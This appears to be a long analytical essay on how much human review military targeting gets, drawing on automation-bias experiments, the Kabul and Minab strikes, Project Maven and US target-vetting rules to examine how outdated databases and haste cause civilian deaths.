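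That might still be useful in target selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program nominates 100 buildings, of which 90 are military and 10 are not, and that a longer review only makes people more sceptical.

| | Quick review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Non-military buildings rejected, out of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Military buildings rejected, out of 90 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 88 | 75 |
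| Non-military buildings left on the list | 8 | 5 |

The long review gets a smaller share of decisions right, but it leaves three fewer non-military buildings on the target list. The 20 military buildings it wrongly rejects are still there next week, when someone can review them again, whereas a ship's captain who wrongly decides that a missile is harmless has no chance to reconsider. More time can therefore make target selection safer than real-time engagement even if it doesn't improve accuracy, as long as rejecting a target does little harm and commanders let reviewers do it.

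### What tasks lasting seconds show about reviews lasting hours

These experiments show that people often follow bad advice from a machine, even when they have been told that it is fallible or are experts in the task. Cadets followed it less than civilians did. The experiments are most relevant to very short reviews. One Israeli officer gave a figure of twenty seconds a name for Lavender, which would be close to laboratory conditions, although Kahn and colleagues think that reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong.

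The experiments are a poor guide to how often analysts make mistakes when they have several hours. Participants saw a fixed picture and chose an answer, whereas an analyst with that much time can request another picture, ask a colleague who knows the district, or find out when somebody last checked the database entry. The experiments allowed none of these steps, which are the main reasons to expect more time to help.

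Long reviews also have problems that a ten-second task leaves out. Analysts get tired and have other folders waiting. They may have spent weeks arguing for a target, and their superior may want it approved. Very few of the targets they see may be wrong, and people tend to stop looking for something they rarely find. Experience may not protect them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites evidence that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

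A test with complete target folders and known errors would be closer to the real job, especially if some analysts could request more evidence. Without such a test, the best evidence about long reviews comes from real strikes, where conditions are less controlled and the consequences are much more serious.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August they followed one around the city by drone for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at several places, pick people up and load containers, and concluded that he was moving explosives. They fired when the car stopped in a courtyard.

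Crootof recounts that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

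The drone crew and analysts had far more time than any participant in the experiments, and they kept getting new evidence. But almost everything they saw was ambiguous, because an aid worker and a bomber might both drive around the city, collect passengers and load containers. An observation helps to tell two explanations apart only if it is more likely under one than the other.

A rough calculation shows how long surveillance can make a biased observer more certain. Suppose that the chance that a driver is an attacker is 10% at the start, so that the odds are 1 to 9. The observer then sees eight acts, each of which an attacker and an innocent driver are equally likely to do. The odds should stay at 1 to 9. But an observer who expects an attack may read each act as twice as likely from an attacker, and so double the odds every time:

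> 1 to 9 → 2 to 9 → 4 to 9 → ... → 256 to 9

After one act, this observer puts the chance of an attacker at 18%. After eight, the estimate is about 97%, although nothing that happened should have changed it. An observer who had watched for only an hour and seen one act would have made a much smaller mistake.

Although the surveillance lasted eight hours, the staff had much less time for the final decision, because they had to keep the car in view and believed that an attack could come at any moment. Said found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time. Someone with the afternoon free and the job of finding an innocent explanation might have looked up who owned the buildings where the car stopped. Waiting would have given the staff more footage, but they needed a different kind of evidence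 to identify the man.

Crootof also blames confirmation bias for the US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in October 2015, which killed at least 42 people. Two disasters aren't enough to establish how often long observation misleads people, because when a crew holds fire because of what it saw over hours of watching, there is no strike to investigate and usually no public record. But the Kabul strike does refute the strongest version of the second premise, that people who can watch a target for long enough will find out what it is.

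### The case that software reduces harm

According to Crootof, experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. In these cases, a force attacked people or places it had mistaken for the enemy. In the rest, it may have identified the target correctly but harmed civilians nearby. The finding counts incidents, not deaths, and does not separate snap decisions from long reviews. But it suggests that checking a target's identity could prevent at most about half of such incidents. If better reviews prevented four in ten misidentifications, total incidents would fall by a fifth.

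It also gives supporters of AI-assisted targeting their best argument. If half of the incidents come from not knowing who or what is there, tools that help people identify what they see could save many lives. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that AI could "improve the quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed (quoted in Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). Crootof, who is critical of how the Pentagon chooses targets, thinks the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included instructions to use AI tools for that purpose, and it later hired about 166 people to work on the problem. Under Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, the Pentagon dropped the policies and cut the posts.

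Supporters can add that people already make terrible mistakes without software. The right comparison is between people who have the software and people who do not, and automation bias alone does not determine which group does better. The pathology specialists made some new errors because of the AI but still did better with it overall. A force could also benefit if its software corrected more misidentifications than it caused.

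The evidence from war is much weaker than the argument. Hicks was describing what AI could do. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as the rate of civilian harm fell. This suggests that commanders need not give up successful missions to protect civilians, but the finding is not about AI. The experiments on aircraft and tissue show how people respond to advice, but they do not measure whether a military system makes strikes more accurate.

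Software can also detect an object without helping people understand what they are seeing. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Project Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, as Shabibi recounts. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software corrected the observers' oversight, but the people who then decided what to do about the vehicle made a mistake.

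### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's image recognition reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars published Shabibi's analysis comparing alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, and the table adds the number of deaths per 100 strikes.

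| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes, at least | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The numbers are small enough that the rise from one strike in seven to one in five could be due to chance.

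Other things changed at the same time. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule that forces had to be nearly certain that they would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), US Africa Command officials said the number of strikes was growing because Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets.

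The looser rules preceded Maven by about nine months, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. Comparing the months just before and just after December 2017 would separate the two changes better, but would probably be inconclusive with so few strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to work out how much AI contributed to the harm.

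The first Maven models also performed poorly, correctly identifying objects less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. It is not known whether they did as badly in Somalia, where the developers had collected their first training footage. Today's models are presumably much better, so the Somali figures are a poor guide to their accuracy. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures do not support that claim for the early system, or show that the system made each strike more dangerous.

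They also leave out how long anyone spent reviewing each target. That information is partly public for one strike in 2018. A US drone killed a woman and a child in a truck after months of "target development", according to an investigation by The Intercept that Sahan Journal republished. The Pentagon acknowledged the two deaths in its inquiry, which found that the staff had followed standard operating procedures.

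## When a target is approved long before it is struck

A review describes a target as it was on the day of the review. The fourth premise, that scrutiny at selection still holds at the moment of attack, therefore depends on what happens at the site afterward as well as on how well people do their jobs. A planner's folder on a building may be years old, whereas the information a ship's crew has when firing at a missile may be poor but is only seconds old.

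### How a target list goes out of date

Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, every entry is right at the start, and a fixed share of the sites change use each year. If nobody rechecks the list, then:

> wrong entries after t years = 1,000 × (1 − (1 − yearly share)^t)

| Share of sites that change use each year | Wrong after 1 year | Wrong after 5 years | Wrong after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 49 | 96 |
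| 2% | 20 | 96 | 183 |
| 5% | 50 | 226 | 401 |

At 2% a year, the figure after ten years is 183 rather than 200 because some changes happen at sites whose entries are already wrong. The rates are invented, but the ages are realistic. US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. At 2% a year, a 20-year-old list of this size would have 332 wrong entries.

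Most of these errors would probably not kill civilians, since bombing an abandoned depot mostly just wastes a bomb. But if one in 20 of the changed sites had become a school, a clinic or housing, the ten-year-old list would include about nine such places.

Finding the original mistakes on a target list does not keep it accurate, because sites change use after they are approved. Suppose a list of 1,000 sites starts with 50 mistakes, and analysts remove half of the remaining original mistakes each month. Each year 2% of the sites change use, and nobody looks for changes. After four months, about three of the original mistakes are left and about seven new ones have appeared, which is close to the lowest total the list will reach. After a year it has about 20 wrong entries, nearly all of them new, and after two and a half years it has about 50 again.

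Rechecking can prevent this. If reviewers went through the list once a year and caught four in five of the changed sites, the number of wrong entries would stay between about 5 and 25. But they would need new evidence, or at least a fresh look at the old evidence. Reviewers who only reread the entries would catch none of the changes, and the recent review date could make an entry look more reliable than it is.

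### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Its building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

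This information was publicly available. The Airwars (2026) record of the strike cites a Reuters investigation which found that the coloured walls were visible in satellite images by 2018. The school had also been online for years, with dozens of photographs of the children.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US armed forces, still had the building coded as a military target. That code was probably correct when first entered. The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

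The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an unnamed US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets did not know.

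Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He relied at least partly on public reporting, so his letter adds little independent confirmation.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, the picture dated from about 2019, several years after the fence went up and a year after the coloured walls were visible from space. The reviewers may therefore have had the evidence in front of them. If so, asking what the building was would have helped more than getting a newer picture.

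Minab is therefore a failure of the third premise as well as the fourth. The entry became wrong because the site changed, which no earlier review could have prevented. It stayed wrong for a decade because later reviewers missed the change or did not record it where it mattered, even though they were not rushed by a missile in the air or a vehicle about to drive off.

The DIA's priorities may help explain this. The New York Times reports that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. President Trump then made the navy a top target of the war. The lowest-priority entries in a database are likely to be the oldest, and a new war can make them urgent.

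The no-strike list should have been a second safeguard. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Updates stopped after Hegseth cut the office responsible. If the military misses that a building has become a school, the school can remain on the target list and be missing from the no-strike list.

### Warnings that the data was old

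Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays this account and adds that analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began.

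A warning that an entry is old is much weaker than a warning that the building is a school. The same alert on hundreds of entries does not show a commander which of them are dangerous, and checking them all may mean postponing part of the attack. The alerts do show that the system had identified a known risk and that somebody had a reason to look again. The 2019 note identified the building as a school, but the note was in the wrong place.

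Normal practice offered two more chances to catch the mistake. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Former military leaders and other experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing the usual process, and it is unclear what anyone did in this case or whether Central Command used an optional vetting step.

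The officials who spoke of expediency were discussing a fixed building that could not escape, in a war that the United States and Israel had started themselves. Leaving one building on the base until the second day would have put them at little disadvantage, especially as US forces could return to the site. The New York Times found that the base was hit again within about two hours of the first strikes.

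### The morning of 28 February

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the staff in Minab heard that bombs had started falling on Tehran at around 9:40, they began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. Many of the bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

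Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A mother said the school called her at 11:08 and her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck. Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45, but the survivors' times fit better with the first reports on social media, which appeared shortly after 11:30. After the first explosion, the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that part of the building.

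If Zakeri's timing is right, nobody could realistically have seen what the first missile hit in time to stop the second, so only a check before the launch could have saved the people in the prayer room.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two cruise missiles, and Airwars records at least two. Iran's education ministry, the Los Angeles Times and Just Security say there were three. The Associated Press could not establish the number, but its analysis of satellite images showed damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Some of the people who heard three explosions may have counted a missile that hit the base.

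The reported death toll has also changed over time. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead. OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) repeats that figure as a reported total that includes pupils, teachers and other staff.

| Source of the count | Dead | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times, March | at least 175 | mostly children |
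| Iranian state media, repeated by OHCHR, March | 168 | pupils, teachers and other staff among them |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 of them children |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 of them children aged 13 or younger |

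Airwars identified all 157 by name, so 157 is the best-supported minimum. Its upper estimate is 168. The UN mission's figure is the same as Airwars' and may not be an independent count. Some reports give 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, probably because somebody mistook the early total death toll for the number of children killed.

### An inquiry without a published report

By 11 March, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry had told The New York Times that the United States was responsible and that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report, also based on an unnamed official, that a formal investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike.

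The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay after that to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the attack on the school "correlated" with US strikes on the base. His statement came close to an admission but did not accept blame.

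Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would release them "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump, who had earlier blamed Iran, said around the same time that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 23 October. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

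Without the report, the evidence is uneven. Satellite images establish that the building had become a school, and Airwars has the names of the dead. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, matched a video to the location. It shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. But the evidence for the old DIA coding, the bypassed alerts and the part played by AI comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists and may have wanted to protect their own agency or blame another. The analyst's 2019 note is little better documented.

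### Old data or reliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite pictures, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

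Bloomberg's September account, based on people involved in the internal review, gives software a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises it as a chain of failures that included the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Maven Smart System had included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had too much confidence in its recommendations. Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier wars to minutes.

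Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

Reports also conflict on the role of Claude, the language model connected to Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's description of the system fits the Times account. Neither account shows that Claude played any part in choosing the school.

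The two accounts of Maven conflict less than they seem to, because people could have put the site on a list years earlier and Maven could have recommended it from that list in February. Bloomberg's sources spoke six months later, when the inquiry had gone much further, so their claim that Maven recommended the site deserves more weight than the early statements that technology was unlikely to be at fault. The main open question is whether the recommendation made people check less than they otherwise would have.

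If somebody had copied the analyst's note into the target database in 2019, the school would probably have come off the list, whatever software Central Command used. Without Maven, staff using the same database would still have seen a building coded as military, and earlier reviews had accepted that coding. With more time before the attack, they might have noticed the school, but reviewers had missed it before, when they were not preparing for the first day of a war. The old record was therefore probably the more basic cause. Haste and trust in Maven may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the last opportunity.

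The software may still have contributed to the error. Just Security warns that a tool which takes in old target codes without checking them can make a mistake look like the result of careful analysis. A reviewer who would question a database entry last edited ten years ago might not question it after a modern system has ranked it as a priority. AI could have found the school, as Albergotti says, but only if somebody had given it recent pictures or public information and asked it to look for changes.

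Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, does not fully side with either view. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He spoke to Albergotti about the danger of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

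### The UN mission's finding and the American position

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, created in 2022, reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. Shalev (2026) writes in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the investigators contacted Washington three times and got no reply, so they worked without the American records.

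The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident. This agrees with the leaks from the American inquiry, but it does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the website Antiwar.com, the mission blamed inadequate verification and described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly and that this was enough to make the attack wilful.

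News reports name different war crimes. Anzalone and Shalev quote a finding of "launching an indiscriminate attack", which concerns a failure to direct an attack properly at military targets. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which concerns aiming at something civilian.

The legal dispute is mainly about what state of mind must be proved to convict those responsible. Before the UN report, Just Security argued that a mistake caused by an old database falls well short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which the United States has not joined. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security still thought the strike probably broke the duty to verify targets under Article 57, and suggested that a US court-martial could try a service member for dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have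 to prove neglect of a known duty, but not intent to hit a school.

Just Security also wrote that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong. The alerts that CNN later reported bring the case closer to that standard, but they concerned the age of the data. If the inquiry shows that a commander knew of the 2019 note, the argument for recklessness becomes much stronger. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

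The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Its public position consists of Cooper's statement about a correlation, Trump's doubts, and Hegseth's promise to release the report later. But Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

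When the school strike became a scandal in the United States, a similar case from the Kosovo war had been on record for 27 years. In 1999 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

The New York Times attributes the mistake to outdated maps and poor intelligence work. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told a congressional committee that maintaining databases was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Almost the same explanation could apply to Minab.

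The Belgrade bombing shows that old information and misplaced trust can lead a force to bomb the wrong building without any AI. AI could still have made a difference in Minab, since software can make such mistakes more likely. The mistakes also differed, because the CIA had the wrong building in Belgrade, while the Americans in Minab apparently had the building they meant to hit, but its use had changed. Confirming the coordinates alone could not have caught either mistake, because in both cases the weapons would have gone where the planners intended.

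Two disasters 27 years apart cannot show how often early approvals go wrong. The age of the Syrian data and the state of the no-strike list suggest that old entries are common, but it is unknown how many are wrong. Even if the fourth premise holds for most targets on a list, it may be unsafe to rely on for any particular one.

### What a final check has to cover

If the analysts finished their folder on the four sheds last year, they need to answer three questions before an attack instead of repeating all of the work. The answers go out of date at different speeds.

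The first is identity, or whether these are the buildings that the folder describes. Because buildings stay in place, analysts can settle this early by comparing the coordinates with a recent picture and with a source that did not come from the same database. This check could have prevented the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade.

Analysts also have to establish how the target is being used now. Sheds listed in a target folder may still be where the folder puts them but now house a school, so this check belongs in the last days or weeks before an attack. Analysts can compare new pictures with old ones, search public listings, and look for notes in databases that do not feed the target list. They should be able to name something recent that supports the military classification, because the absence of a correction proves little when nobody has looked for one. If they cannot, the attack should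 be postponed.

The last question is whether civilians are at the target, which can change within minutes. A weekly routine can help with planning, but someone has to check as close to the time of the attack as possible. With a cruise missile, that means checking before launch or before the last moment when someone can redirect it. People may still arrive while the missile is in flight.

This question matters even when the first two questions have good answers. If the planners of the Minab strike had known about the school, they could still have lawfully attacked the naval base beside it, as long as they took precautions and did not expect excessive civilian harm. They would then have needed to know that Saturday was a school day, that hundreds of children were probably next door at eleven in the morning, and that the building would be much emptier at night.

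## Rules and procedures that decide how much review a target gets

Analysts can check whether the four sheds are still a rocket depot only if someone gives them the time. There is usually plenty of available time to review a fixed building, but how much of it becomes allotted time depends on the organisation's rules. These rules set, for example, how many days an intelligence agency has to answer, how many targets arrive in one batch, who may skip a check, and how old a folder may get before someone has to reopen it.

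For US forces, many of these rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction that applies to the services, the regional commands and the defence agencies that support them. Later editions may contain different figures.

### From nomination to approval

Any US command, service or supporting agency can nominate the sheds for development. The joint force then has to run an independent quality check on the folder and returns it with detailed feedback if it falls short. The folder goes to vetting only after this check.

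Four agencies vote in vetting: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They look at nine elements: the target's identity, location, function code, description, role, importance to the enemy's wider system, critical parts, the expected effect of striking it, and the sources for this information. They vote on whether the sheds really do for the enemy what the database lists them as doing, not on whether attacking them would be wise or lawful.

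An agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain because it has no expertise or no intelligence on the target. If an agency does not answer, the staff must record that no vote arrived, rather than count it as an abstention, and tell the commander or whoever validates targets on the commander's behalf. This rule is sensible because an overworked agency could otherwise let targets through by falling behind.

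Four agencies can vote on a target and still do very little checking. Suppose the National Security Agency has no intercepts from the sheds and the CIA has no source nearby, so both abstain. The DIA agrees because its own record lists a depot, and the imagery agency because its picture shows four long roofs. No agency has voted against the target, even though none has evidence of a rocket.

Operations staff and lawyers handle the next step, validation. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, but the joint force commander decides, or delegates the decision to another general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The sheds are validated twice, first for planning, when they join the target list, and later for engagement, when they join the prioritised list for a particular operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the two because the rules of engagement and the danger to nearby civilians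 keep changing, and they do not want a temporary concern to exclude a target from the plans altogether. Staff can instead put such a target on the restricted list and record who imposed the restriction, why, for how long and who may lift it.

If the no-strike check leads staff to conclude that the sheds are a school, they remove the sheds from every target list for that planning effort. But the instruction prescribes no list for rejected candidates, though staff "could" add them to the no-strike list in certain cases. A school can therefore be removed from one plan without gaining any protection in the next. Staff also need to check that sites on the no-strike list still belong there, because a school can lose its protected status if the enemy turns it into a barracks.

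The collateral damage estimate is part of the last and most detailed stage of target development. If there is a building of concern within a set radius of the sheds, the folder must include what it is, how far away it is and in which direction. Commands should bring targets to this stage "where feasible" before nominating them for attack, so a target can go forward with the estimate unfinished. A high estimate sends the decision up to the secretary of defense or the president, so an error that lowers the estimate can also reduce the review. If the record lists a school as a barracks, for example, the forecast of civilian deaths may be too low, which would leave the decision with officers who have many more targets to approve.

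In NATO operations, the member states add a level of political review. The North Atlantic Council, where they all have a seat, approves the kinds of target that commanders may attack. Each country also applies its own law and can keep its own forces out of a strike. More people can therefore reject a target, although they may all be relying on the same target folder.

### How long vetting takes

Agencies normally have ten working days to answer a vetting request. If the joint force marks the request as expedited, they have at most 48 hours, and the force can ask for an even faster answer. Because agencies can vet only a limited number of targets, each session should contain about 20.

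The next table applies these figures, assuming each agency puts one analyst on the batch, working eight-hour days for a routine request and two ten-hour days for an expedited one.

| Targets in the batch | Routine, 10 working days | Expedited, 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 hours each | 1 hour each |
| 100 | 48 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
| 1,000 | under 5 minutes each | 72 seconds each |

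Four hours is enough to read the folder on the sheds closely and compare its pictures with newer ones. To spend four hours on each of 1,000 targets within the ten days, every agency would need 50 analysts. With one analyst each, working through one batch after another, the agencies would need 500 working days, or about two years. A force that wants to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war can vet them all properly beforehand, but it has to start early or borrow a lot of people.

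The Joint Chiefs of Staff tried to stop commands from treating everything as urgent. A command requesting expedited vetting has to name an imminent chance to strike, an unplanned requirement or a new constraint, and explain what the force risks by waiting. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough. Commands may not use expedited vetting to speed up routine target development, and they have to justify any batch of more than 20 targets.

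However, these are duties to give reasons, and the instruction leaves it to the joint force to use the fast route "judiciously". It sets no fixed limit on batch size, so a commander planning a very large first day can presumably write one justification for all the targets. The agencies could reply that they cannot vet so many in the time available, but the same commander then decides whether to proceed without their votes.

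### Which checks a commander can skip

The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow commanders to skip vetting, but recommend against it and warn that it may significantly increase the risk to the operation. They require validation before a candidate becomes a target. When time is short, commanders can adapt how they validate and list targets, as long as an authorised person still adds each target to the list.

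The legal check is therefore required even when the command skips vetting, the outside check of the facts. This is a strange order of priorities, because the legal advice depends on those facts. A lawyer who reads that the sheds hold rockets will advise on an attack against a rocket depot, but if the command skipped vetting, perhaps nobody outside it has checked that claim.

Some exception to the four-agency vote is necessary, because a rocket launcher that will drive off in 20 minutes would be gone before the agencies could vote. But commanders may also skip the vote for targets that are not about to disappear, such as a building that has stood in the same place for 30 years, where doing so saves only the staff's time.

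### When an approval expires

Each joint force has to set a maximum age for the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence on a target passes that limit, staff must notify the validation authority, the target comes off the list, and the agencies should vet it again before it goes back on. On paper, this is a good way to deal with buildings that change use after approval.

Each command chooses how long a target can stay on the list before it must be vetted again, and how well this works depends on that limit. A command with too few analysts has a reason to choose a long limit, because a short one removes targets from the list faster than the staff can vet them again.

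Before the limit, the agencies should re-vet a target only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does. This saves a lot of unnecessary work on sites that have not changed, but a change that nobody notices will not lead to re-vetting before the limit.

In deliberate planning, staff must revalidate target graphics, the pictures in a target's folder, every five years. In a crisis, they must revalidate all the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin. If a reviewer decides that an old graphic is still valid, the reviewer adds a "revalidated" date and leaves the production date unchanged. A seven-year-old picture can therefore have a revalidation date from last month, and how reliable that date is depends on whether the reviewer compared the picture with anything newer.

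The instruction also allows only the organisation responsible for a record in the official target database to change it. Everyone else has to send a change request. This protects the database from careless edits, but an analyst who spots a playground at a target site must know where to send the request, and someone has to act on it. In the case of the school in Minab, the analyst's note was reportedly stored in a tool with no link to the database.

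### Staff whose job is to look for civilians

The people who nominate targets usually answer to a commander who wants targets. In Gaza, according to an Israeli officer, superiors shouted at staff to bring more targets. An organisation that wants someone to argue against nominations has to staff that role separately.

For a while, the Pentagon had roughly 166 staff carrying out its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the purpose of the policies as helping commanders understand where civilians were, finding ways to reduce the risk to them, examining incidents afterwards and using the lessons in later operations. Much of this work has no strike deadline, so staff can do it months before anyone needs the result.

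If 50 of those 166 people had spent ten working days on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have had four person-hours for each target, the same as under routine vetting. This is only an illustration, since the 166 worked across the whole department and many had other duties. By this rough estimate, checking a large target list for schools and clinics takes a few dozen people a couple of weeks, a small effort for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day.

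The Pentagon cut the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Crootof writes that it also scrapped the policies, but Just Security finds that the legal and policy framework formally remains, with far fewer resources. The difference may be small in practice, because a policy has little effect if nobody has time to apply it. The law also requires part of the framework. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but needed Congress to repeal the requirement to have one.

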